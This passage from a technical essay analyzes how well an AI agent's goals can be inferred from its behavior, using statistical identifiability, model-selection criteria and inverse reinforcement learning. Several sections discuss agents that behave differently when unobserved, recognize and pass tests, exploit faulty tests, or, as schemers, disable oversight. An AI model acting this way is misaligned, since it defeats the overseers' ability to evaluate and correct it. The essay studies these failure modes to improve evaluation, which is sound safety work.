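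If two hypotheses give every observed choice the same probability, each choice multiplies their odds by 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = prior odds

The odds therefore stay the same no matter how long the record is, as they did for "get the coin" and "go right" on CoinRun's training levels. Statisticians call such hypotheses unidentifiable from the data.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* uses the ultimatum game to show how harmful this can be. A Proposer offers a division of a pot of money, and a Responder accepts or rejects it. If the Responder rejects, both get nothing. A Responder that has often rejected unfair splits may dislike unfair treatment, or it may expect to play again and want a reputation for punishing low offers. In the article's model, one number represents the dislike and another represents the expected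 future gain. The Responder's decisions depend only on the two combined, so past games can't reveal how much each contributes, however many are observed.

The difference matters once both players know that there will be no further games. Suppose the pot is $10 and the Responder has always rejected offers below $4. If it did so to build a reputation, it will now accept $1, but if it dislikes unfairness, it will still insist on $4. A Proposer who considers the reputation motive 80 percent probable expects to keep $7.20 on average by offering $1, and is certain to keep $6 by offering $4. It therefore offers $1, and gets nothing if the Responder dislikes unfairness. Watching more of the earlier games would not have changed that estimate of 80 percent.

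Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when the observer knows an agent's whole policy, meaning its probability of every action in every situation. If the agent follows the softmax rule, two kinds of change to its reward have no effect on its behavior. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R with

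R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. That amount is the same whichever action the agent takes there, so it doesn't affect which action it chooses.

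The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a button opens either a left or a right room with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 10 from the left room and −10 from the right, a second gets the reverse, and a third gets 0 from either. All three expect an average reward of 0 from pressing the button, so they press it equally often. If the odds change to 60–40 in favor of the left room, the first agent expects 2 from pressing and the second expects −2.

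Neither change matters while the environment stays the same, because the rewards still rank all policies in the same order. But Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the environment's dynamics, however small, can make two previously equivalent rewards differ as much as any two rewards can. With rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, odds of 51 to 49 would make the button worth 20 to one agent and −20 to the other. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. These are worst cases that allow rewards of any size, so an observer with good reason to rule out extreme rewards can do better.

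### A parameter the record never exercises

Two hypotheses can also fit a record equally well when one has an extra parameter. Suppose the agent in the original two-door example made all 1,000 choices, including its 90 mistakes, in front of a camera it knew about. Under H1, the agent has one error rate, ε. Under a two-rate hypothesis, its error rate is ε when the camera is on and a separate rate, δ, when the camera is off. The record contains no choices made with the camera off, so both hypotheses have the same log-likelihood, about −302.5.

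The two-rate hypothesis has one more parameter, so BIC divides its weight relative to H1 by the square root of 1,000, about 32, and AIC divides it by about 2.7. The exact marginal likelihood imposes no penalty at all. If both hypotheses have the same prior on ε,

P(D | two rates) = ∫ L(ε) p(ε) dε × ∫ p(δ) dδ = P(D | H1) × 1

where L(ε) is the likelihood of the record at error rate ε. The integral over δ is 1 because δ does not affect the likelihood and its prior probabilities add up to one.

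The table shows how much this affects a prediction of the agent's next choice with the camera off. Its values are based on equal priors for the two hypotheses and a uniform distribution over δ.

| Method | Weight of the two-rate hypothesis | Predicted chance of a mistake, camera off |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 3% | 10% |
| AIC | 27% | 20% |
| Exact marginal likelihood | 50% | 30% |

BIC fails here because its derivation assumes that the likelihood has a peak that narrows in every direction as the record grows. The likelihood is flat in the direction of δ, however long the record is. The Fisher information for δ is therefore zero, which makes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix zero, and the formula behind BIC divides by the square root of that determinant.

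AIC's penalty is also mistaken, because δ has had no chance variation to fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives the two hypotheses the same score.

Drton and Plummer (2013) treat the general problem in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. A model is singular if its Fisher information matrix can fail to be invertible, as it does here. For many singular models, the log marginal likelihood is lower than the maximized log-likelihood by λ log n, apart from smaller terms. If the prior is smooth and positive everywhere, λ can range from zero to k/2, the value BIC uses. The two-rate hypothesis has k = 2, so BIC uses λ = 1, but the correct value is 1/2.

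The same problem affects a hypothesis that an agent switches at random between two goals. If the agent has only one goal, the data can't determine both how often it switches and what the second goal is. Drton and Plummer simulated a statistical version with a three-parameter mixture of two bell curves. On the doubled scale that AIC and BIC use, BIC's penalty is 3 log n. The simulated penalty grew as 2.98 log n when the data came from two curves, but only as 1.62 log n when they came from one, close to the theoretical 1.5 log n. BIC therefore overstates the evidence against a second component when there isn't one.

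The correct value of λ depends on the truth, which the observer doesn't know. Drton and Plummer average over the possibilities. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) instead averages the log-likelihood over a flattened version of the posterior distribution, which requires no knowledge of the truth. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) lists deep neural networks among the singular models, so the issue also arises outside toy examples. But for a short list of goals with a few parameters each, an observer can usually compute the marginal likelihood directly.

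BIC's error gets worse as the record gets longer. After a million choices in front of the camera, BIC would divide the weight of the two-rate hypothesis by 1,000. The observer would be almost certain that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching, despite having no data on its unwatched behavior. An observer who finds separate rules for watched and unwatched behavior implausible should give the two-rate hypothesis a low prior, such as 1 percent. The probability would then stay at 1 percent until the observer had relevant evidence.

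*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result for safety tests of language models. It calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Under the paper's assumptions, good behavior in a finite set of tests shows only that an agent belongs to a class whose members all behave well in those tests and may behave differently elsewhere, not that the agent is aligned. The result also covers agents without any strategy, since a model that has merely overfitted to the look of test prompts can produce the same test results.

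The theorem is conditional and doesn't show that any particular agent behaves differently when unobserved. Santos-Grueiro also says that tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring compliance within their range. If the signal is imperfect, some tests will look like ordinary use to the agent, and its behavior in those tests is evidence about the parameter that the other tests provide no information about.

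### Motives that training may not separate

Some researchers think very different goals are likely to predict a trained AI system's behavior equally well, because training itself selects for behavior. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed this idea in the behavioral selection model, an account of which motives would lead an AI to act in ways that cause training to preserve those motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that would do about equally well under this selection.

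Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed AI's behavior, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers seek that influence as a means to a further outcome, such as long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together earn high scores. Suppose training rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. A fitness-seeker passes the tests to get the reward, and a schemer passes them to reach deployment. A kludge may have separate drives to make tests pass and to please the user. All three would exploit a faulty test if they could get away with it.

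After deployment the three may act very differently. A schemer could have reason to disable oversight once that became feasible. A kludge has motives tuned to its training tasks, so it is less likely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. An observer who sees only the training record has little basis except the prior for choosing among these forecasts.

Two hypotheses about an agent's goal sometimes predict exactly the same behavior. One kind of fitness-seeker wants reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards, with more distant ones discounted. Developers often train language models with a single reward at the end of each episode. Redwood Research points out that every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so the two motives call for identical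 behavior. They can call for different behavior if rewards arrive at several points during the episode.

Redwood Research says that when different motives produce the same behavior in training, the outcome depends on "implicit priors", meaning properties of the motives other than how well they score. A single goal that applies everywhere may get reinforced in more situations than a narrow one, which would favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges of narrow goals. But a schemer needs a rule for what to do when seeking influence no longer serves its further goal. Training never uses that rule, so the part of the network that implements it might atrophy, or never form.

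That rule resembles δ in the two-rate hypothesis. The behavioral record doesn't count against it, so any case against schemers has to come from what training tends to produce, which an observer would express as a prior. The atrophy argument is reasonable, but it concerns mechanisms and doesn't supply a value for that prior, and neither do AIC and BIC.

One objection to the behavioral selection model is that the three families are only approximately equal in fitness, so small differences could still distinguish them. If two motives differ by 0.001 nats per action, a million recorded actions separate them by 1,000 nats. But to use such a small difference, an observer would need an extremely accurate model of how each motive leads to action, and nobody has one.

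The model also leaves out how an AI's motives might change as the AI reflects on them, or as its copies influence one another during deployment. These processes could matter more than selection in training. Redwood Research expects real systems to have impure motives with blurry boundaries, and thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

Some tests might distinguish an AI that cares only about reward in the current episode from a schemer. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while a schemer has a reason to hold back to avoid losing its chance of deployment. However, the AI may not believe the offer, and training it against such tests could teach it to distrust such offers.

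Some motives are easy to infer from behavior. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested how well classifiers could recover the motives of simulated language-model agents with 36 behavioral profiles, using more than 1.5 million sequences of behavior. The classifiers identified the agents' goals with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, but identified the belief systems agents used to interpret their objectives at most 34 percent of the time. Agents with different goals evidently behaved differently in these simulations, so the high accuracy for goals is little evidence of how well classifiers could distinguish motives that training has selected for producing the same behavior.

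### Looking for motivational structure

In 2026 some alignment researchers argued that the study of AI character should go beyond describing typical behavior. They proposed studying a model's motivational structure, meaning the relatively stable drives and values behind its behavior and the priorities that determine which of them prevails in a conflict. Two models could answer almost every ordinary request identically and differ only when, say, helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm.

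Besides ordinary behavior, the proposal calls for data from interventions that make rival motives lead to different actions, and for data on the model's internal activity, which may differ even when its behavior doesn't. Researchers would try to reconstruct an implicit "constitution", a ranked set of priorities, from the model's actions, explanations and internal processing. Even a partial ranking could help predict which drives give way to others under pressure.

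The proposal assumes there is a structure to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many similar attributions of beliefs and goals might predict the same behavior in every situation people care about, and that there might be no fact about which one the system really has. If so, choosing among those attributions is pointless, but the choice also has little practical effect. This does not apply to the fitness-seeker and the schemer, which are expected to act differently after deployment.

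A harder problem for the proposal is that internal evidence also needs interpretation. To infer a goal from a network's activity, researchers need a hypothesis about how the network represents goals, and that hypothesis can be wrong. Maps of a model's motives can also become too complicated to use. The proposal's proponents accept that the structure they are looking for may not fit ordinary words such as "drive" and "value".

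Experiments can reveal more about an agent's goal than passive observation can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites Amin and Singh's result that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the observer sees everything relevant, and that the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

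An observer who can't run decisive experiments can at least report how ambiguous the agent's goal remains. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests describing the whole set of rewards consistent with a model's behavior, which might let developers bound the probability of harmful actions. This set can be informative because a competent agent's past behavior partly determines what it will do in new environments, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead computes a posterior distribution over rewards and uses its spread to measure the remaining ambiguity. However, a narrow posterior may reflect a narrow prior, because the two are identical where the data carry no information.

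### Ninety-nine boring days

In all of these cases, more data of the same kind do not change the odds. If the observer is wrong about how the agent plans, more data can even increase the observer's confidence in a wrong goal.

AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behavior on 99 of the 100 days. The right goal would predict all 100 if combined with a perfect account of the person's plan, but with a slightly inaccurate account it could predict fewer than 99.

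Suppose an AI agent goes through ten such cycles, 1,000 choices in all, and has two options each time. The wrong goal, "do the boring task", mispredicts 10 choices, or 1 percent. The observer pairs the right goal with a flawed planning assumption, and it mispredicts 15, or 1.5 percent. Each hypothesis has one fitted parameter, its error rate. Their log-likelihoods are

wrong goal: 10 log 0.01 + 990 log 0.99 = −56.0

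right goal: 15 log 0.015 + 985 log 0.985 = −77.9

The two hypotheses differ by only five predictions in a thousand, but the difference of 21.9 nats favors the wrong goal by about 3 billion to one. AIC and BIC give this same ratio because both hypotheses have the same number of parameters. With a uniform prior over error rates, the exact marginal likelihood gives 2.6 billion to one.

The observer's near-certainty about the goal is only as reliable as the flawed planning assumption it depends on. If a better assumption reduced the right goal's mispredictions from 15 to 5, the right goal would lead by about 45 billion to one. Under BIC, it would still lead by more than a billion to one even if the better assumption needed another fitted parameter.

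The error also leads to bad forecasts. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a shortcut to the goal becomes available, an observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict more boring tasks.

### Can more detailed predictions rescue the right goal?

One objection is that the example records too little of the student's behavior. A student who wants to pass an exam studies every day but also concentrates on the topics the exam will cover, while one who studies for pleasure might choose other topics. If the observer records which chapter the student reads, the right goal should predict those choices better. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable.

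In the example with 1,000 choices, the right goal trails the wrong one by 21.9 nats, or 0.022 nats per choice. Recording one more detail of each choice would close that gap if the right goal made the detail just 2.2 percent more probable, on average, than the wrong goal did. That is a small advantage for a hypothesis that correctly explains why the agent acts as it does.

Steinhardt and Evans warn that accurate explanations have sometimes predicted worse than less accurate ones. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, and researchers built language models with that structure. Simpler n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, scored better. Tree structure mattered mainly in rare sentences with long or nested dependencies, so modeling it correctly added little to the average score. An agent's long-term plans might similarly affect only a few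 of its recorded choices. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra attention to predictions closely tied to the goal.

A hypothesis that predicts well across many new situations can still misdescribe what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue to smoke even if a universally effective treatment for smoking existed. Bob may be addicted or in denial without valuing smoking, yet the hypothesis that he values it predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined circumstances. A forecaster could safely use that hypothesis, but an assistant trying to serve Bob's interests should not offer him cigarettes because of it.

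### Alice's procrastination

A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can also produce misplaced confidence in a short record of its behavior. Steinhardt and Evans suppose that Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 unit by working on it and gets a reward R for completing it, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never, but the actual Alice waits until the last possible day.

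They inferred R from Alice's choices under two planning assumptions. The first was that Alice is rational apart from softmax noise of unknown size. Under this assumption, after she had waited six days, R was almost certainly less than 1, which would mean that she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she finally did the work, the estimate of R returned almost to its starting point, because a high level of noise now best explained her whole sequence of choices.

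The second assumption allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which future outcomes lose value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly afterward. Someone who discounts this way may keep putting off an unpleasant task despite caring about the result. Under this assumption, the inferred probability that Alice didn't care never became high.

Mistakes about what an agent knows can mislead an observer in the same way. If someone walks to a closed café, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk. Likewise, an AI agent that goes to an empty room may be looking for something it wrongly believes is there.

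### Which planning assumptions tolerate error?

No observer can get every assumption about an agent's planning exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate determine this for the three most common assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, which are that the agent is perfectly optimal, that it follows the softmax rule, and that it maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (maximum causal entropy). They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

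By that standard, the assumption of perfect optimality allows no error. Optimal behavior also reveals less, since it shows which policy is best but usually not how the others rank. The softmax assumption allows error only in the noise level, and maximum causal entropy only in the weight on the bonus for randomness. If the observer needs to know only which policy is best, the softmax assumption allows much more error. It is enough that the agent takes every action with some probability and the best one most often.

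This is mostly good news for the two-door methods, which fit ε or σ to the data. Errors in other planning assumptions are more serious. None of the three assumptions is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor or the environment's dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that such an error can lead to a distance between rewards of at least about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

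Suppose an agent values a gem at 2 and a coin at 1, and its discount factor is 0.95. It passes up an immediate coin for a gem ten steps further away, because the delayed gem is still worth 2 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.2. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the gem must be worth at least 2.9 coins. If the agent were offered an immediate choice between one gem and 2.5 coins, it would take the coins, but the observer would predict the gem.

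Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in an observed policy can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and they acknowledge that such agents may be unlikely in practice. All their theorems concern what can go wrong with unlimited data, not how often it does. They cite experiments by Chan and coauthors in which wrong assumptions about human behavior caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate assumptions reduced them.

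An observer could try to infer both the goal and the planning assumption from the same behavior. But Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest combination of the two does not solve the problem, because degenerate combinations always remain available, such as one that treats the agent as perfectly rational and as wanting to do exactly what it does. The observer therefore needs other information about how the agent plans, such as its training setup or tasks for which its goal is already known.

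## Can the weights be tied to situations the agent has not met?

An observer often knows something about where an agent will work next. AIC does not use this knowledge, because it assumes that new data will come from the same distribution as the record. Moll, Steel and Montgomery argue in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that this assumption is unlikely to hold for predictions about future observations. An observer can instead reweight the record to match the situations expected in deployment, or watch the agent in new conditions and score the hypotheses there.

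### Reweighting the record

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered cases in which the mix of situations changes but the response to each situation stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The observer multiplies each choice's log-probability by how much likelier its situation is in deployment than in the record:

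Σᵢ w(sᵢ) log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, H), where w(s) = p_deployment(s) / p_record(s)

A situation that is twice as common in deployment as in the observed record therefore counts double. For fixed parameter values, the weighted sum has the same average as the log-likelihood of an equally long record from deployment.

In the original two-door record, the coins were behind each door half the time. If they will be behind the wrong door 90 percent of the time in deployment, the 500 choices made with the coins there get a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the other 500 get 0.2. H1 allows only one error rate, and its best-fitting value rises from 9 to 10.4 percent. H2 has a separate rate for each position of the coins, so its estimates stay at 7.2 and 10.8 percent.

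The penalty for complexity also changes, because a large weight magnifies the chance variation in a choice. Repeating AIC's derivation with these weights gives a penalty of about 3.4 points for H1 and 4 for H2, compared with 2 and 4 under AIC. H2's advantage in fit is now only 1.4 points, so H2 leads overall by about 0.7 points instead of 2.

H1 now predicts behavior in this deployment better, but it is no more likely to be true. If coins will always be behind the wrong door, H1's fitted rate rises to 10.8 percent, and the two hypotheses make identical predictions in that deployment. A criterion aimed at that deployment therefore doesn't distinguish between them, even though they differ on whether the agent is drawn to coins.

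Shimodaira found that when a model is correctly specified, unweighted fitting is best in large samples. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) explains why with a short proof. In each situation, the true hypothesis has an expected log-likelihood at least as high as that of a false one, and the difference is the KL divergence between them. The true hypothesis therefore predicts best on average under any mix of situations, and weighting only makes its parameter estimates less precise. But this doesn't help an observer find the true hypothesis, because a false one may match it in every recorded situation.

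### Rare and missing situations

The weighted criterion becomes unstable when situations that will be common in deployment were rare in the record. Suppose coins were behind the wrong door in only 10 of 1,000 recorded choices, but will be there 90 percent of the time in deployment. Each of those 10 choices gets a weight of 90, and each of the others gets about 0.1.

If the agent's real error rates are 7.2 and 10.8 percent, it will make mistakes in 10.4 percent of its choices in deployment. H1's weighted estimate of this rate depends almost entirely on the 10 rare choices, and each mistake among them raises the estimate by 9 percentage points. About 32 percent of such records contain no mistake among the 10, which gives an estimate of about 0.7 percent. About 8 percent contain three or more, which gives an estimate of at least 28 percent.

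For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira recommends weights between these extremes, chosen with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss. One way to get such weights is to raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows how this affects H1's estimate in the example, and its last column gives the root-mean-square distance from the true 10.4 percent.

| Power | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
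|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 7.2% | 0.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 1/2 | 8.0% | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 1 (full weighting) | 10.4% | 8.8 points | 8.8 points |

Full weighting is right on average, but in a single record of this length it usually does worse than no weighting. The observer also has to know how common each situation will be in deployment, and can at best make a rough estimate for a product that anyone can use.

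Weighting can't correct for situations that never occurred in the record. The ratio's denominator would be zero, and there would be no choices to weight. Each move in CoinRun's training levels had the same probability under "get the coin" as under "go right", so the two hypotheses stay tied under any weights. The focused information criterion, which targets one chosen quantity instead of a whole distribution, has the same problem if the record contains no information about that quantity.

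### Scoring hypotheses under new conditions

The penalties in AIC and BIC address errors from estimating parameters with a limited record. These are the main errors in interpolation, where new situations lie among the old ones, and they shrink as data accumulate. Extrapolation error arises when a hypothesis that fits the old situations has the wrong form outside them. After ten million training levels, an observer would know the error rate under "go right" almost exactly. If the agent then turned back for a coin, and the hypothesis had given that move a probability of 1 percent, the log loss for that move would still be 4.6 nats.

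Rabinowicz and Rosset (2018) note in *Assessing Prediction Error at Interpolation and Extrapolation Points* that AIC relies on in-sample error, which is the error at the recorded points and can't be used to estimate error elsewhere. They propose other estimators for new points, but collecting data at those points is more direct.

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, formalized this remedy for psychology. The researcher first divides the experimental conditions into a calibration set and a generalization set, then fits every model to the calibration data and checks that the parameter estimates are precise. Keeping those estimates fixed, the researcher checks that the models make clearly different predictions for the generalization set and selects the one that predicts it best. The method needs no penalty for complexity,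 because no model was fitted to the generalization data.

Cross-validation also tests predictions on data that a model hasn't seen, but those data come from the same conditions as the data used to fit the model. With a very large sample, the two halves are nearly identical, so the second half adds almost no information. The generalization criterion remains informative even with unlimited data.

Busemeyer and Wang demonstrated the difference with simulated choices between gambles. The model that generated the choices included a variance term, which makes choices less consistent when the possible payoffs differ widely. They compared three other models. One had two parameters and included the variance term, but wrongly assumed that the value of money rises in proportion to its amount. The other two, with one and six parameters, left out the variance term. The researchers fitted all three to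 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, then tested them on 12 with larger payoffs. Each condition had 2,000 choices, and the scores below are averages over 55 repetitions. Both columns show how much worse each model did than the true one, so lower is better.

| Model | AIC difference, small and medium payoffs | Twice the log-likelihood deficit, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, no variance term | 840.8 | 6,420 |
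| Six parameters, no variance term | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters, with variance term | 176.8 | 272 |

The six-parameter model's AIC was 132 points better than the two-parameter model's. Under BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, the lead would have been about 98 points. On the large payoffs, the six-parameter model predicted about 1.5 nats per choice worse than the true model, while the two-parameter model was less than 0.01 nats worse. The extra parameters had approximated the effect of the variance term over the range of payoffs in the calibration data, and the approximation failed outside that range.

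The main assumption is that parameters keep their values across conditions. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) relied on it to compare eight models of learning. Each participant's parameters were estimated from one gambling task and used to predict the same person's choices in another. An observer of an AI agent would similarly assume that the agent's error rate, or the strength of its attraction to coins, stays the same from the record to the test.

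In the two-door example, an observer could put five times as many coins behind the wrong door. If the pull is proportional to the number of coins, the fitted H2 predicts mistakes in 23 percent of choices, while H1 still predicts 9 percent. If H2's figure is right, each such choice favors it by about 0.085 nats on average, more than 40 times as much as a choice in the original record. But the estimate of the pull from that record is too imprecise for this test, because the 95 percent confidence interval for λ allows predictions from about 9 to 47 percent. Under Busemeyer and Wang's procedure, the observer would collect more calibration data before running the test. They also describe a Bayesian version that averages the predictions over the uncertainty in the parameters.

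### Ten tests against a thousand choices

Separating tests are even more useful when two goals have agreed on every choice so far. Suppose goals A and B predict the same action in each of 1,000 ordinary choices, and the agent fails to take that action 5 percent of the time. The observer then creates ten situations in which A and B call for different actions. The agent does what A predicts nine times and what B predicts once. If mistakes are as common as before, the evidence multiplies the odds in favor of A by

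(0.95/0.05)⁹ × (0.05/0.95) = 19⁸ ≈ 17 billion

The 1,000 ordinary choices leave the odds unchanged. Even an observer who initially thought B a million times as probable as A would now favor A by about 17,000 to 1. With equal numbers of parameters, AIC and BIC give the same ratio.

The ordinary choices do help by providing the error rate. The table shows how much the result depends on assuming that this rate also applies to the tests.

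| Assumed error rate in the tests | Evidence for A over B |
|---|---|
| 5 percent, as in the record | 17 billion to 1 |
| 20 percent | 66,000 to 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 50 percent, equally probable | 170 to 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 100 percent, equally probable | 1 to 1 |

The tests provide no evidence in the last row because an agent that pursues B and errs 90 percent of the time would produce the same results as one that pursues A and errs 10 percent of the time. Hardly anyone would say that an agent with a 90 percent error rate is pursuing B. But unfamiliar situations can make a trained network much less competent, so it is worth checking that the agent still avoids obstacles and finishes its routes during the tests, as the CoinRun agent did.

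The calculation also treats the ten tests as independent. If a network always responds the same way to the same input, repeating an identical test nine more times adds no evidence. Varying the position of the coin, the obstacles and the background makes it less likely that one irrelevant feature explains all the results.

A third goal might predict the same nine choices. Similarly, "reach the end wall" was still a possible goal for the agent in CoinRun after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

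### If the agent recognizes a test

The most serious assumption is that the agent behaves in tests as it would in deployment. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an agent with goal B would recognize the tests and act throughout as an agent with goal A would. The results are then at least 1 percent as probable under B as under A, so the tests can't favor A by more than 100 to 1. With ten tests, that limit replaces the figure of 17 billion. A thousand tests wouldn't raise the limit, because an agent that recognized all of them would pass all of them.

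An observer can raise the limit only by making the agent less likely to recognize the tests, for instance by placing them within ordinary work. If the chance of recognition falls to 0.01 percent, the limit rises to 10,000 to 1. But estimating such a small chance requires evidence about what the agent notices, which the test results don't provide.

### How many environments identify a reward?

Choosing between two goals is easier than finding out how much an agent values every outcome. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an observer could find out all of these values by choosing the environments in which to watch the agent.

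They first set aside ambiguities that no experiment can remove, which they call representational. Adding the same amount to the reward for every state, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes what an agent prefers. An agent that values every state equally may do anything, so no behavior can rule out that indifference. The remaining ambiguity is experimental, meaning that the agent hasn't faced a choice that would resolve it.

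In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. A maze with different walls can show that y is rewarding too. Another can show that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives some idea of the relative values of x and y.

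An observer who could create any environment with the same states would need few experiments. In the first stage, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the most valuable state. The same procedure finds the least valuable one.

In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in its current state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of leading to the best state, its current state lies 70 percent of the way up the scale from worst to best. The observer searches for this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and can do this for all the states at once.

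The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 100 states, 21 environments are enough. Seven identify the best state, seven identify the worst, and seven locate every other state to within 1 percent of the scale.

Real observers usually have much less control. Amin and Singh therefore also considered an observer limited to a fixed collection of environments, such as mazes that differ only in their walls. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that rules out the largest volume of possible rewards in the worst case. It rules out nearly as much as the best possible strategy and needs only a logarithmic factor more environments.

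They tested it on 10-by-10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and method left a maximum error above 5 in the estimated rewards, which is enough to confuse a minor reward with a major one. They report that choosing several mazes with their algorithm identified the rewards effectively.

The theory assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same rewards in every environment. The halving procedure is particularly sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong choice sends the search into the wrong half of the range. If 5 percent of choices are wrong, repeating each choice three times and following the majority would reduce the error rate to 0.7 percent, provided the mistakes are independent.

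A more basic limit is that some situations are too dangerous to create. Developers who want to know whether an AI would disable its oversight can't safely give it a real chance to do so.

### Which actions can an observer rule out in advance?

If nobody can test the agent in the new environment, the observer has to predict its behavior there from its behavior elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how far this is possible when the observer knows what the agent wants but not what it believes. In the paper's setup, the agent has a set of beliefs about how its actions and other events cause outcomes, called a world model, and chooses the action that is best according to this model. The main results also rely on the assumption that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment.

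In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. Blood pressure, Z, also matters. In training, 40 percent of patients had Z = 1. The AI may now have to treat patients who take a second drug that always sets Z to 1. The table gives the share of patients who end up healthy. Its last two rows are based on two world models that agree completely about the training data.

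| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in training | 40% | 60% |
| Patients in training with Z = 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Patients on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first world model will choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and an AI with the second world model will choose treatment 0. Nothing in the training data shows which model the AI has, because the models differ only about the other 60 percent of patients, who never had Z = 1 in training.

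Reweighting the record would be misleading here. If the observer gave all the weight to patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 would seem better, by 100 percent to 50. But patients who have Z = 1 naturally may differ from those who have it only because of a drug. Importance weighting assumes that the response to a situation stays the same, and the second drug may change that response.

The training data still limit what the AI can believe. Patients who naturally have Z = 1 make up 40 percent of the total. All of them become healthy with treatment 1 and half do with treatment 0, which is 40 and 20 percent of all patients. At one extreme, the AI could believe that everyone in the other 60 percent would become healthy with treatment 0 and nobody would with treatment 1. Treatment 0 would then lead by 80 percent to 40. At the other extreme, it could believe the reverse about that 60 percent, and treatment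 1 would lead by 100 percent to 20. The AI's preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference in expected health, can therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The general condition compares the worst case for one action with the best case for another. If the agent has no other information about the individual case, the observer can rule out action d\* when some other action d satisfies

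E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_d\*[Y | z] P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

Here Y is the outcome the agent wants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is the value that the new environment imposes. P_d(z) is how often that value occurred in training when the agent took action d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average outcome in those cases. The left side uses the worst possible outcome for d in all other cases, and the right side uses the best possible outcome for d\*.

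The paper proves that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If no alternative action satisfies it, the observer can always construct world models that fit the training data and in which d\* is the best choice. No analysis of the same data could then rule out that possibility without further assumptions.

In the medical example, the same success rates would rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the training patients had Z = 1. When the action doesn't affect z, as here, the condition cannot hold if z occurred in half the cases or fewer, however large the difference in success rates. We can therefore predict an agent's choices in a new situation from these data alone only if that situation was already common.

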